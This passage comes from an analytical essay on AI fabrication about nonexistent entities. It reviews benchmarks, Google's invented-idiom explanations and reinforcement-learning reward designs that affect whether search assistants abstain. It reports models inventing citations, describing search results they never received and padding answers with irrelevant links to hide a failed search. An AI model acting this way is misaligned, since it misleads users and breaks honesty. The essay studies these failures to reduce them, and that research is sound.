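The most direct remedy is a page explaining that the thing was invented, because later searches can then find accurate information. After the BBC article, Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, and Google's summary replied that none were known for it. But ChatGPT first answered a similar question by listing well-known reporters as hypothetical champions, and mentioned the hoax only when pressed.

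Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, compared chatbots' answers before and after it published its own articles. It asked about false claims, fake images and mislabelled videos circulating online. Again, most of these do not involve nonexistent entities. It lists more than 30 wrong answers from before publication and seven from afterwards. ChatGPT gave several of the earlier wrong answers listed and none of the later ones. Other news coverage and changes to the models could account for part of the improvement.

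Six of the seven later mistakes repeated earlier ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still treated a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. The seventh was a new error by Grok, which had attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani before the fact check and afterwards wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

Debunkings can also help the original claim spread, because they repeat it. After Germain's exposé, the *Business Insider* reporter Katie Notopoulos published a rival page naming herself the champion, but it failed to displace him. He suspects this was partly because of his own BBC article, which described the ranking as false but also put his name and the contest on a much more prominent site. An assistant that matches words while missing the denial could treat such an article as support for the claim.

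Corrections may not last, either. Seer published its actual staff retention rate to counter the copied review, and Perplexity cited the figure the same day. When Perplexity later changed the sources it used, the citations disappeared. Seer knew the claim was circulating and had a reason to keep correcting it. Nobody has a similar reason to correct the humorist's post about a strike at Dock Hill, so it could remain the only account of the strike for years.

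## Fabrication with search switched on and off

A page like the humorist's can make an answer worse, because an assistant that would have abstained on the Dock Hill strike now has a date to repeat. A search that finds no strike of that name can make the answer better. To find out which happens more often, researchers need to ask one model the same questions with and without search. Xie and colleagues did this with unanswerable questions and found that abstention fell slightly with search, but their questions mostly involved well-known unknowns and misconceptions. Researchers have good measurements of how models handle plausible invented names without search, but only scattered observations of how they do with it.

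### Invented names without search

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models on invented names without a search tool. They tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on the full set of 62,411 names. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each reply abstained. The table gives the average fabrication rate for the six models. The last column covers the 1,854 invented "social issues", the category that contains the Dock Hill strike.

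| Question | All invented names | Invented social issues |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| When did it happen? | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| Where did it happen? | 28.7% | 27.5% |
| What is it? | 33.4% | 34.0% |

Overall, the models fabricated about twice as often when asked what a thing was as when asked whether it existed. But for social issues, they fabricated no more often when asked for an event's date than when asked whether the event was real. One reason may be that the answer "no exact date survives" counts as an abstention.

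Fabrication rates varied widely around these averages. Across the four questions, Gemma 3 12B fabricated 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. Larger models don't always fabricate less. On a sample of 1,200 invented entities, Qwen 3 14B supplied a date for 10.0% and Qwen 3 32B for 33.4%. Specialist training doesn't reliably reduce fabrication either. On invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM 7B fabricated 89.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for its general-purpose counterpart.

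Google's newer models have improved on questions about dates but not on questions about invented technical terms. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied dates for 37.8% of the sampled entities, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 10.8% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 14.3%. When asked what invented technical terms meant, the models supplied meanings for 33.2%, 37.0% and 41.6%, in the same order.

### What Jung and Gonen noticed about search

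Jung and Gonen saw web search help commercial assistants "in many cases", but they didn't count those cases. The closest they came to measuring the effect was their check of 2,260 names, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search flagged 104 as existing. That is 4.9% of the names, excluding 150 lookups that failed or gave an empty reply. Without search, the same model treated 7.1% of the 2,260 names as real when asked whether they exist.

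This suggests a drop of about two percentage points, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different prompts and scoring, and some of the 104 flagged names may belong to real things. The question also left little room for improvement, since the model was already right more than nine times in ten. Search could help much more on the date question, where Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated 37.8% of the time, but the researchers didn't ask that question with search on.

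Jung and Gonen give three reasons why search doesn't solve the problem. A search for a rare but real term may find a few pages, but the model may still describe the term wrongly because it learned so little about it in training. In languages other than English, a search may find too few pages about real things, which would make the assistant abstain too often. And some organisations can't let a model search because of privacy, safety or cost. They point out that errors often matter most in these organisations, such as those in health care and national security.

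All three reasons are sensible, but none explains why an assistant with a working search tool would fabricate about an invented English name. A better explanation is that a search usually returns near matches and loosely related pages. Jung and Gonen also argue more broadly that models are poor at recognising the limits of their own knowledge. Search doesn't remove that weakness, since the model usually decides whether to search.

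### Search and invented citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with search on and off. Its questions were meant to be harder than those in the usual tests, because models with search can already answer nearly all the easy ones. GPT-5-thinking with web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one agreed answer.

Their 950 questions cover law, academic research, medicine and programming, and most are about real things. They took most of the legal questions from a study of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues (2025), but chose only types that invite open-ended answers, such as bar exam questions. The legal results therefore don't test how a model responds to a case that doesn't exist.

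Each conversation had three turns, with a second model writing the follow-up questions, and the prompt required a citation for every factual claim. A judging system looked up the cited source and checked whether it existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, the judge marked a whole response as a hallucination if it contained one or more invented packages, functions or installation commands.

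| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5: no search | Claude Opus 4.5: search | GPT-5.2-thinking: no search | GPT-5.2-thinking: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search greatly reduced fabrication overall, halving the average rate for Opus 4.5. The rate rose slightly in two cells of the table, Opus 4.5 on programming and GPT-5.2-thinking on law, but both rises are small enough to be chance. The rise for Opus 4.5 was about 20 of 600 responses. Still, search clearly didn't help Opus 4.5 with programming as it helped GPT-5.2-thinking, whose programming rate halved.

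Programming is the subject closest to nonexistent entities, because its errors are largely names for things that don't exist. For example, a model may call "read_jsonl" from the data library pandas, which has no such function. The opposite results for the two models suggest that having a search tool isn't enough. Fan and colleagues used each company's default search settings, and Opus 4.5 may have searched less often for such names, but they don't report how often either model searched.

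When a model cites a paper that doesn't exist, it is also fabricating information about a nonexistent entity, in this case one it invented. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how many claims had a source that failed the check. Subtracting this from the total gives the share of claims that cited a real source but didn't match its contents.

| Research questions | Source failed the check | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
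|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, both models made about four-fifths fewer citations that failed the check. Not all the failures without search were invented papers, because the strict judge could reject a real article over a page number that was off by one. But the drop is too large for such details to explain.

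For GPT-5.2-thinking, this accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them fell only from 47.2% to 46.2%. Fan and colleagues note that GPT retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the search results. A model that can't open a paper can confirm that it exists but has to guess at much of what it contains.

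The unsupported claims matter more than the bad citations for Dock Hill, because a date taken from a page about Hem Heath has a real source and would pass the first check.

Another reason not to apply the fall in bad citations directly to invented names is that the gain from search may well be smaller for them. When a model looks for a source, it can drop a paper it can't find and cite another one. When the user supplies an invented name, the model has no replacement and has to contradict the user.

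Models can also repeat an invented reference later in the same conversation. Without search, GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in its first replies to research questions and later repeated 34 of them. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. If an assistant starts searching only in the second turn, the conversation may therefore already contain an invented source.

A much smaller comparison, the pilot for *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026), found a similar pattern in citations. Perplexity with live search fabricated nine of 123 citations (7.3%), while Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, answering from memory, fabricated 32% to 44%. The paper goes too far in concluding that fabrication is a property of a model's memory, not of language models in general. Perplexity still fabricated some citations with search on. The pilot also covered only two entities and compared different products, so Perplexity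 might have done better for reasons other than search.

### Invented items and obscure real ones

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions to see when models abstain. The questions on art and academic research used the same wording for invented items and obscure real ones. For instance, they asked who wrote a paper that doesn't exist, and who wrote a real paper with fewer than 50 citations. Other questions covered invented or extremely obscure matters in geography, history and science, such as the height of "Mount Everbriar".

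The models abstained more often on the invented artworks and papers than on the real ones. The researchers suggest that an invented item usually leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves just enough for the model to guess. GPT-5.2-thinking also abstained much more often than the version of GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on the obscure real items.

Search was probably off in this test. The paper doesn't mention using it for the test, and the models included DeepSeek's, which the researchers didn't run with search in the main benchmark. The result therefore doesn't show that search makes models good at spotting inventions. If anything, it means search has less to correct when an invention is easy to recognise.

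This doesn't necessarily conflict with PhantomBench, where models treated invented names much like rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. The rates for invented names correlated strongly with those for rare real names (0.78) and weakly with those for common ones (0.31). A strong correlation doesn't require equal rates. If models abstained on invented names 20 percentage points more often than on rare ones in every combination, the correlation would still be perfect.

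The names also differ in how real they sound. Jung and Gonen built theirs from pieces of real names, so "Dock Hill miners' strike" sounds like many real events, while "Mount Everbriar" sounds like something from a fantasy novel. A test of search that used fantasy-sounding names would start from a low fabrication rate and might show little benefit, and developers would learn little from it about plausible names.

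### Google's explanations of invented sayings

In April 2025, people found that they could type almost any made-up phrase into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation from AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the summary said it meant that you can't deceive someone a second time after tricking them once. Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got a confident explanation that harmless people can't stop large disasters.

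The fabrication lies in presenting such a phrase as an established saying. Guessing what it would mean isn't a fabrication in itself, and the guess about the badger is quite good. Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, partly defended some of the explanations. A summary could have included the same guess after a note that the phrase doesn't seem to be in use.

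Google had the evidence for such a warning. Android Authority noticed that the results page with an invented explanation also showed a notice that there were no results for the exact phrase. It is unclear whether the language model received that notice. If it didn't, passing the notice to the model might have helped, as null results helped some of the assistants in the index-hole experiment.

The explanations also changed between searches. PC Gamer's *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms* describes two searches for "Never cook a processor next to your GPU". One summary explained the phrase as advice against pairing a weak processor with a powerful graphics card, and the other as a warning against repairing a graphics card in the oven. A user who repeated the search would have had good reason to doubt both answers.

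Google had known about this kind of weakness for a year. *AI Overviews*, its 2024 post about earlier mistakes such as the answer to "How many rocks should I eat?", named nonsensical queries as an area to improve and noted that such questions often fall into data voids. PC Gamer's writer found one phrase, "Never send an AI to do a human's job", for which Google withheld the summary, but a colleague who tried the same phrase got an explanation that cited a character from *The Matrix*.

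Google has sometimes defended its summaries by saying they rest on web pages. In Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, a Google executive argues that a disputed statistic wasn't technically a hallucination, because Gemini is "grounded in the web" and several sites repeated the figure. This defence could apply to the humorist's post about Dock Hill, but not to a saying that a user had just invented.

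These reports show that search doesn't always prevent fabrication about a nonexistent phrase. They can't show whether search made fabrication more or less likely, because nobody recorded the same model's answers with search off. They are also a poor guide to how often fabrication happens, since people share the funniest failures and seldom post correct replies.

### Later tests of Google's search features

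According to TechSpot, the startup Oumi analysed 4,326 searches using SimpleQA and found that Google's AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google called the test flawed. SimpleQA asks about real things, so the improvement may not carry over to questions about invented ones.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) allows a more useful comparison because it tested the same products on both kinds of question. The tests ran between May and July 2026, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. They covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, a chatbot within Google Search that remembers the earlier conversation. Both features retrieve web pages before answering.

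| Google feature | Accurate when the answer was known | Rejected a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | 90–100% | about 80% |
| AI Overviews | 85–90% | about 50% |

Only some of the false premises involve a nonexistent entity. When the testers asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data privacy, AI Overviews described a unanimous decision and named a defendant. It also invented a rating by Common Sense Media itself for a Snapchat feature. Other questions were about real things, such as a bill that had not become law but whose "final provisions" the testers asked about.

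AI Overviews performed almost as well as AI Mode on ordinary questions but scored 30 points lower on questions with false premises. Since both features search the same web, the gap must come largely from something else, such as the model, its instructions or the number of searches it makes. Common Sense Media considers the gap a design choice, though it couldn't test that without access to the systems.

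The percentages are approximate because each is based on a fairly small number of questions. The 280 prompts in this part of the study covered both features, both account types, and questions about recent events as well as false premises. Google told the researchers that it had since made changes to address some of the prompts, but the researchers had not verified those changes.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

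No one seems to have measured yet how much search changes how often a model fabricates about the same plausible invented names. Jung and Gonen used such names but didn't measure the effect of search. Fan and colleagues switched search on and off but asked mostly about real things. Common Sense Media tested products in which search was always on.

A suitable experiment could give each model the same question about each name, such as when the event took place, under four conditions:

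| Condition | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| No search tool | How often the model fabricates from memory |
| Search available, with the model deciding | The benefit that a user would normally get |
| Search required for the full name | The loss from not searching, or from searching for the wrong thing |
| Search required, with every search returning a null result | The harm from near matches and loosely related pages |

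The middle two conditions are easy to confuse. Let *s* be the share of questions on which the model chooses to search, *v* its fabrication rate on those questions, and *u* its rate on the others. With search available, the overall rate is

$$F=(1-s)\,u+s\,v$$

Suppose a model fabricates 38% of the time without search, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate for dates. With search available, it searches for half the names and fabricates on 10% of those. If it still fabricates on 38% of the rest, the overall rate is 24%. Requiring a search every time might lower that to 10%. A developer can fix fabrications that happen without a search by making the model search more, but can fix those that happen after a search only by improving how the model reads the results. The real fabrication rate on names the model doesn't search for might be higher than 38%, since a model is probably least likely to look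 up the names that sound most familiar.

The experiment would also need equally obscure real names, to detect when a model wrongly denies that something exists. Jung and Gonen have already assembled 1,193 rare real entities, each with at most 15 matches in their document collection, alongside the sample of 1,200 invented ones.

The test should use newly invented names. Jung and Gonen plan to release their benchmark, and once the list is online, a search could return a page that labels a name as invented. Their software can generate new names, which researchers would have to check against the live web just before the test. The researchers should also save the queries and results to see whether the model received a near match, a loosely related page or nothing.

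The scorer should separate answers that say the thing does not exist from bare abstentions. It should also separate fabrications from silent substitutions, where the model answers about a different, real thing without saying so. With search, silent substitutions could become more common even as fabrications decline, and a simple count of abstentions would not show that shift.

It would also help to report improvements and new errors separately. Let *g* be the share of names on which the model fabricates only without search, and *h* the share on which it fabricates only with search. The net fall in fabrication is *g* − *h*, and with *n* names its standard error is

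$$\sqrt{\frac{g+h-(g-h)^2}{n}}$$

If search prevented fabrication on 15% of 1,200 names and caused it on another 5%, fabrication would fall by a net 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 points either way. The 60 names on which search caused fabrication would be worth studying individually.

Search would probably reduce fabrication on balance, since it sharply reduced bad citations and Jung and Gonen often saw it help. The size of the reduction is much harder to predict, especially for models that rarely abstain after a failed search. Measuring it would be inexpensive. At the one cent per search that Kale reports, two searches for each of the 1,200 invented names would cost $24 per model in each condition, plus the cost of processing the text.

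## How training shapes the response to a failed search

When a search for the invented Dock Hill miners' strike finds nothing useful, the assistant's training partly determines whether it guesses or abstains. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model generates many replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. If "unknown" never receives a higher reward than a wrong answer, this process does not teach the model to say it.

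### Why guessing never loses

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "unknown". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Even a guess with a 3% chance of being right earns 0.03 points on average, so a model should guess to maximize its score.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points. Guessing is worth p − c(1 − p), which is more than zero only if

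$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a three-point penalty and 90% with a nine-point penalty. The guess with a 3% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.94 points under a one-point penalty, so the model should abstain. Rewarding abstention has the same effect. If "unknown" earns *a* points and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing has the higher expected score only when *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than *a*.

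Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why fabrication survives later training. They prove that if a test awards only 0 or 1, and always 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

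They say the result also covers models with search, because such a test still rewards guessing when the search doesn't produce a confident answer. This follows from the proof, which makes no assumption about where a model's beliefs come from, and is not an experimental finding.

The proof also assumes that some reply other than an abstention earns the point. No date can earn it for the Dock Hill strike. A model that was certain the strike never happened would score zero whether it guessed a date or answered "unknown", so guessing is strictly better only if the model thinks the strike might be real.

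The incentive to guess could even reverse if the test accepted "no such strike took place" as a correct answer. Let e be the probability that the strike is invented and g the chance of guessing its date if it is real. Reporting absence has an expected score of e and guessing has one of (1 − e)g, so reporting absence is better when e is greater than g/(1 + g). If g is 10%, e must exceed about 9%. In theory, a test with a modest share of invented names could therefore favor reporting absence even without penalizing wrong answers.

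### When the score is the reward

A benchmark affects a model only indirectly, through the choices developers make to improve their scores. For search agents the effect is more direct, because the score is often the training reward. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave its model a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt set no limit on searches but didn't mention "unknown" as a possible answer.

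This fits Search-R1's near-total failure to abstain after null results. The reward also depended only on the final answer, so nothing discouraged the model from describing search findings it had never received. Both links are inferences, because nobody has trained an otherwise identical Search-R1 with a different reward and then given it null results.

One of the two training algorithms that Jin and colleagues used, GRPO, shows how the reward treats abstention. The model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average:

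$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question about the real strike at Hem Heath. Two are right, five are wrong and one is "unknown". The average reward is 0.25, so A is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Training therefore discourages "unknown" exactly as much as a false date. If all eight attempts earn zero, the model has no difference in reward to learn from. Attempts at a question about Dock Hill would always earn zero unless the developer accepted some form of abstention as correct.

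Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, measured what this kind of training does to abstention. They compared the open model Qwen2.5-7B with ReSearch, a version that other researchers had trained to search with a reward for correctness only. The prompt told both models to answer "I don't know" if they couldn't solve the question. The test had only 80 questions, all about real things. These counts follow from the paper's percentages:

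| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After training | 41 | 36 | 3 |

The result is more mixed than the paper suggests when it presents this as damage to the model's awareness of its limits. Of the 12 abstentions that disappeared, a net eight became right answers and four became wrong ones, and many users would accept that tradeoff. If the questions had been about invented events, all 12 would have become fabrications.

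### Paying for abstention

Rewarding a model for answering "unknown" can teach it to abstain on everything. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 99.9% of questions after training from scratch with a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining. The GRPO formula may explain why such a small reward can do this. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the size of the reward. If seven attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5.

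The paper's own method, AWA-RL, makes the reward depend on the question. The researchers first measure how often an earlier version of the model, one that never abstains, answers each training question correctly. If that share is p, the basic reward for abstaining is

$$r=1-\max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

The paper's "courage" factor, γ, controls how strongly training favours answering. At the best setting, γ = 0.2, abstaining earns a reward of 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. Guessing becomes the better choice once the model's success rate reaches about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more than expected and raises it when the model abstains less.

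The model first learned by copying 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. It then went through reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions that each required several facts from Wikipedia. The table gives average results on three sets of such questions, with wrong answers calculated by subtracting right answers and abstentions from the total.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
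| Copying only, no abstentions among the examples | 53.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Copying only, 10% abstentions among the examples | 52.5% | 10.9% | 36.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

Compared with reinforcement learning that didn't reward abstention, AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 removed about seven wrong answers for every right answer it lost. The fixed reward prevented about as many wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 6.4 points instead of 2.3. Adding some examples of abstention (second row) cut wrong answers by about ten points and lowered accuracy by only half a point. This approach deserves more credit than it gets in the paper, which dismisses it because adding more such examples didn't increase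 abstention much further.

The researchers also mixed unanswerable questions into the training, with an ordinary 0-or-1 reward. This resembles the idea that invented names alone could teach a model to report absence. With 30% unanswerable questions, a model trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model that had first copied successful searches abstained on 1.8%. It had seen no examples of abstention, so perhaps it rarely tried abstaining and so was rarely rewarded for it. Adding invented names to the training may therefore do little unless the model already abstains sometimes.

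None of these results shows how AWA-RL would handle Dock Hill. The researchers removed training questions that the earlier model always got wrong, which would have excluded every question about an invented event, and the test questions all have real answers. The model was also trained to abstain by replying "not enough information" rather than to report an absence.

*TIAR* (2026) proposes another reward that varies with difficulty. It starts with a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. It then changes the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2p, where p is the chance of a right answer. Guessing is worth 2p − 1 on average, so the threshold is still 50%, but the reward for abstaining on hopeless questions is much larger. This could suit invented names, for which p is zero, if the training includes some.

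### Two methods whose costs are harder to see

In BAPO, the method that Liu and colleagues developed after their 80-question test, "I don't know" receives a reward of 0.5 only if every attempt in the group has failed. An early version that applied this rule throughout training taught a smaller model to give up on difficult questions. BAPO therefore mostly withholds the reward until accuracy stops improving. Even then, it gives no reward for "I don't know" on questions where the attempts produce many different answers, because the model may still be exploring.

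After training on 5,000 questions, BAPO raised a reliability score by 15.8 points on average, and the researchers report no loss of average accuracy. Unfortunately, the score is hard to interpret. As printed, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{reliability}=\text{accuracy}\times(1+\text{abstention rate})$$

By this measure, correctness-only training raised reliability from 49.0 to 53.2 in the 80-question test, although the paper presents that test as evidence of harm. The score also doesn't directly measure the change in wrong answers. If accuracy stayed at 50%, a gain of 15.8 points would mean about 32% of all replies changed from wrong answers to abstentions.

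Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KbSD*, train the reasoning that leads to an abstention as well as the final reply. They sort questions by whether the model usually knows the answer without search and whether the search returns good evidence. If both fail, the model should abstain. A copy of the model receives this information as a hint and writes out its reasoning, and the model then learns to produce similar text without the hint. For questions on which it should abstain, the added loss is

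$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q)$$

Here q is the question, oₜ is the next piece of the hinted copy's text, and π is the probability the model assigns to it. The loss is small when the model would probably have written the same text. A separate penalty discourages the model from abstaining when at least one source is good.

Feng and colleagues built their training questions from two sets of multi-step questions and tested on nine sets. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the "unreliability rate" was 41.2% with their method, 58.0% with an earlier method that used similar categories but no hinted copy, and 69.3% with Search-R1. The rate is roughly the share of wrong answers. It equals 1 minus the sum of the abstention rate and F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, the best possible rate, so the rate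 doesn't measure how many correct answers the method prevented.

The paper does include one case close to Dock Hill. The question is about a conductor, and its reference answer is "invalid question". After four searches returned incomplete and contradictory results, the model replied "I don't know" and received a reward of 0.5. The reward trained it to abstain but not to tell the user that the question was flawed.

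### Agents that don't stop

The experiments above trained fairly small models. Larger commercial models also have trouble stopping, although their training isn't public enough to show why. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie and colleagues ran their 889 flawed questions with and without search, and never told the models that they could abstain. Averaging the paper's figures for the ten models gives these results:

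| Outcome | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Declined for the right reason | 33.1% | 23.0% |
| Declined for a wrong or vague reason | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Answered as if nothing were wrong | 60.6% | 43.8% |
| Used all eight searches without replying | – | 31.2% |

Search made nine of the ten models less likely to decline correctly. But it also reduced unsupported answers in eight of them, mostly because many runs ended with no reply, which at least doesn't mislead the user.

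All ten models also did better when the flaw came in the last step of the question than when other steps depended on it. Qwen3.5-397B declined correctly on 55.4% of questions with the flaw at the end, compared with about 30% of the others. Asking where the person who owned the mine in the year of the Dock Hill strike was born may therefore be riskier than asking when the strike happened.

Many models kept searching after finding enough evidence to decline, in 12% to 58% of such runs depending on the model. Xie and colleagues did not count sparse results or repeated failed searches as enough evidence, but a search for Dock Hill could produce only those.

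Training only on questions that have answers could plausibly produce this persistence, because searching again sometimes earns a reward and stopping without an answer never does. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in tasks such as booking travel and managing files. Each of its 263 pairs of tasks has one version that the agent should complete and a slightly altered one on which it should stop. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had revealed it.

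Models that got better at completing tasks didn't reliably get better at stopping when they should. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but stopped correctly less often. This suggests that training choices affect whether a model stops correctly, although the companies changed much else between versions.

These tasks involve conflicting records, broken tools and risky actions more than nonexistent entities. *Agentic Abstention*, by Luo and colleagues, includes a closer case. According to Liu and colleagues, the study adapts existing tests of shopping, computer use and question answering to make some tasks impossible, then measures whether and how quickly agents stop. In some tasks, the item the agent is searching for is missing, so the agent has to decide when enough searches have failed to stop looking, as it would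 with Dock Hill.

### What users' votes could teach

Developers also train assistants on human preferences. People choose between two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the assistant's reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this training passes on a human preference for confident answers over hedged ones, although the paper doesn't measure the effect.

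Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, provide some evidence about search. They collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared two search-enabled assistants on questions of their own. For about 800 conversations, software checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The researchers then modelled the votes:

$$P(\text{A preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\beta d)}}$$

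Here s is the strength of each assistant, and d is the difference between their replies in some feature, on a standardised scale. The coefficient β was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If the assistants are equally strong, one more unit of either kind of citation raises an assistant's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

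Voters favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. This is a correlation, and replies with more citations may have been better in other ways. The study also didn't look specifically at failed searches, so the consequences for questions about the Dock Hill strike can only be inferred. Suppose one assistant replies in a single sentence that it found no such strike, and another gives a date with five links to pages about other strikes. If voters preferred the second reply, a model trained on their votes would learn to use citations to hide a failed search.

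The preference for longer replies was less than half as strong on simple factual questions, so a short reply saying that the search found nothing might be at less of a disadvantage on those questions than on others. An experiment could test this by showing people both a short reply of this kind and a longer reply to questions about invented names, with and without telling them that the names are invented.

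Developers can also reward citations without relying on votes. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, a judge model gave credit for citing documents that contained the necessary evidence and subtracted points for citing irrelevant ones. Five links to pages about other strikes would have earned little. But a response reporting that no Dock Hill strike could be found might also score poorly, because it has no supporting document to cite.

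## Reporting absence: evidence, wording and answer format

An assistant that finds nothing about a Dock Hill miners' strike has no page to cite, so its only evidence is the failed search. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on whether the search would have found something about the strike if it had happened.

### What a failed search proves

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that absence of evidence usually is evidence of absence for someone who has looked, despite the common motto to the contrary. For example, tracks in the snow are more likely if a bear has visited a cabin than if none has, so finding no tracks makes a visit less likely. The argument fails if nobody looked, or if a friend in the cabin covers up any tracks, because then no one would see tracks whether or not a bear had visited. It also doesn't establish how much less likely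 a visit becomes.

Bayes' rule gives the size, as in the earlier formula for repeated searches. Here p is the probability beforehand that the thing is real, and α is the chance that a search finds it if it is. Assume for now that an invented name never returns a match. After one failed search, the probability that the thing doesn't exist is

$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+p(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose the odds are even, so p is 0.5. If the search finds 95% of real things of that kind, the result is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.025), or about 95%. If it finds only 40% of them, the result is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 63%. The rates in this table are illustrative:

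| Subject | Chance that a search finds it if it is real | Probability that it doesn't exist after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| A national strike | 99% | 99% |
| An academic paper | 95% | 95% |
| A one-day walkout at a small pit | 40% | 63% |
| A firm's internal project | 1% | 50% |

The figure for academic papers is realistic. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, and the first database lookup matched 95.1% of them. Some of the unmatched references were invented, so the chance of finding a real one was slightly higher than 95.1%. The researchers read unmatched references and found that most had failed to match because the source wasn't academic or the software had misread the title.

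The starting odds that a reference is fabricated are often well below even. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined 9,012 references in 50 survey papers on AI and judged 13 to be fabricated. At that rate, if a search that finds 95% of real papers misses a reference, the chance that the reference is fabricated is still only about 3%. İlter's results were similar. A second search failed to find 138 references, and a manual review identified seven of them (5%) as fabricated. Most of the others were real papers, or blog posts, theses and reports that the databases don't cover.

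A search for an invented name sometimes returns a match. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), for example, counts a cited paper as nonexistent if a search finds only the paper that cited it. If one invented name in ten returned a match, a failed search would still make nonexistence 95% likely in the first example and 60% likely in the second. Successful searches would be affected more. If a thing was equally likely to be real or invented before the search, and the search had a 95% chance of finding it if real, a match would make it only 90% likely to be real.

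### "No trace" and "does not exist"

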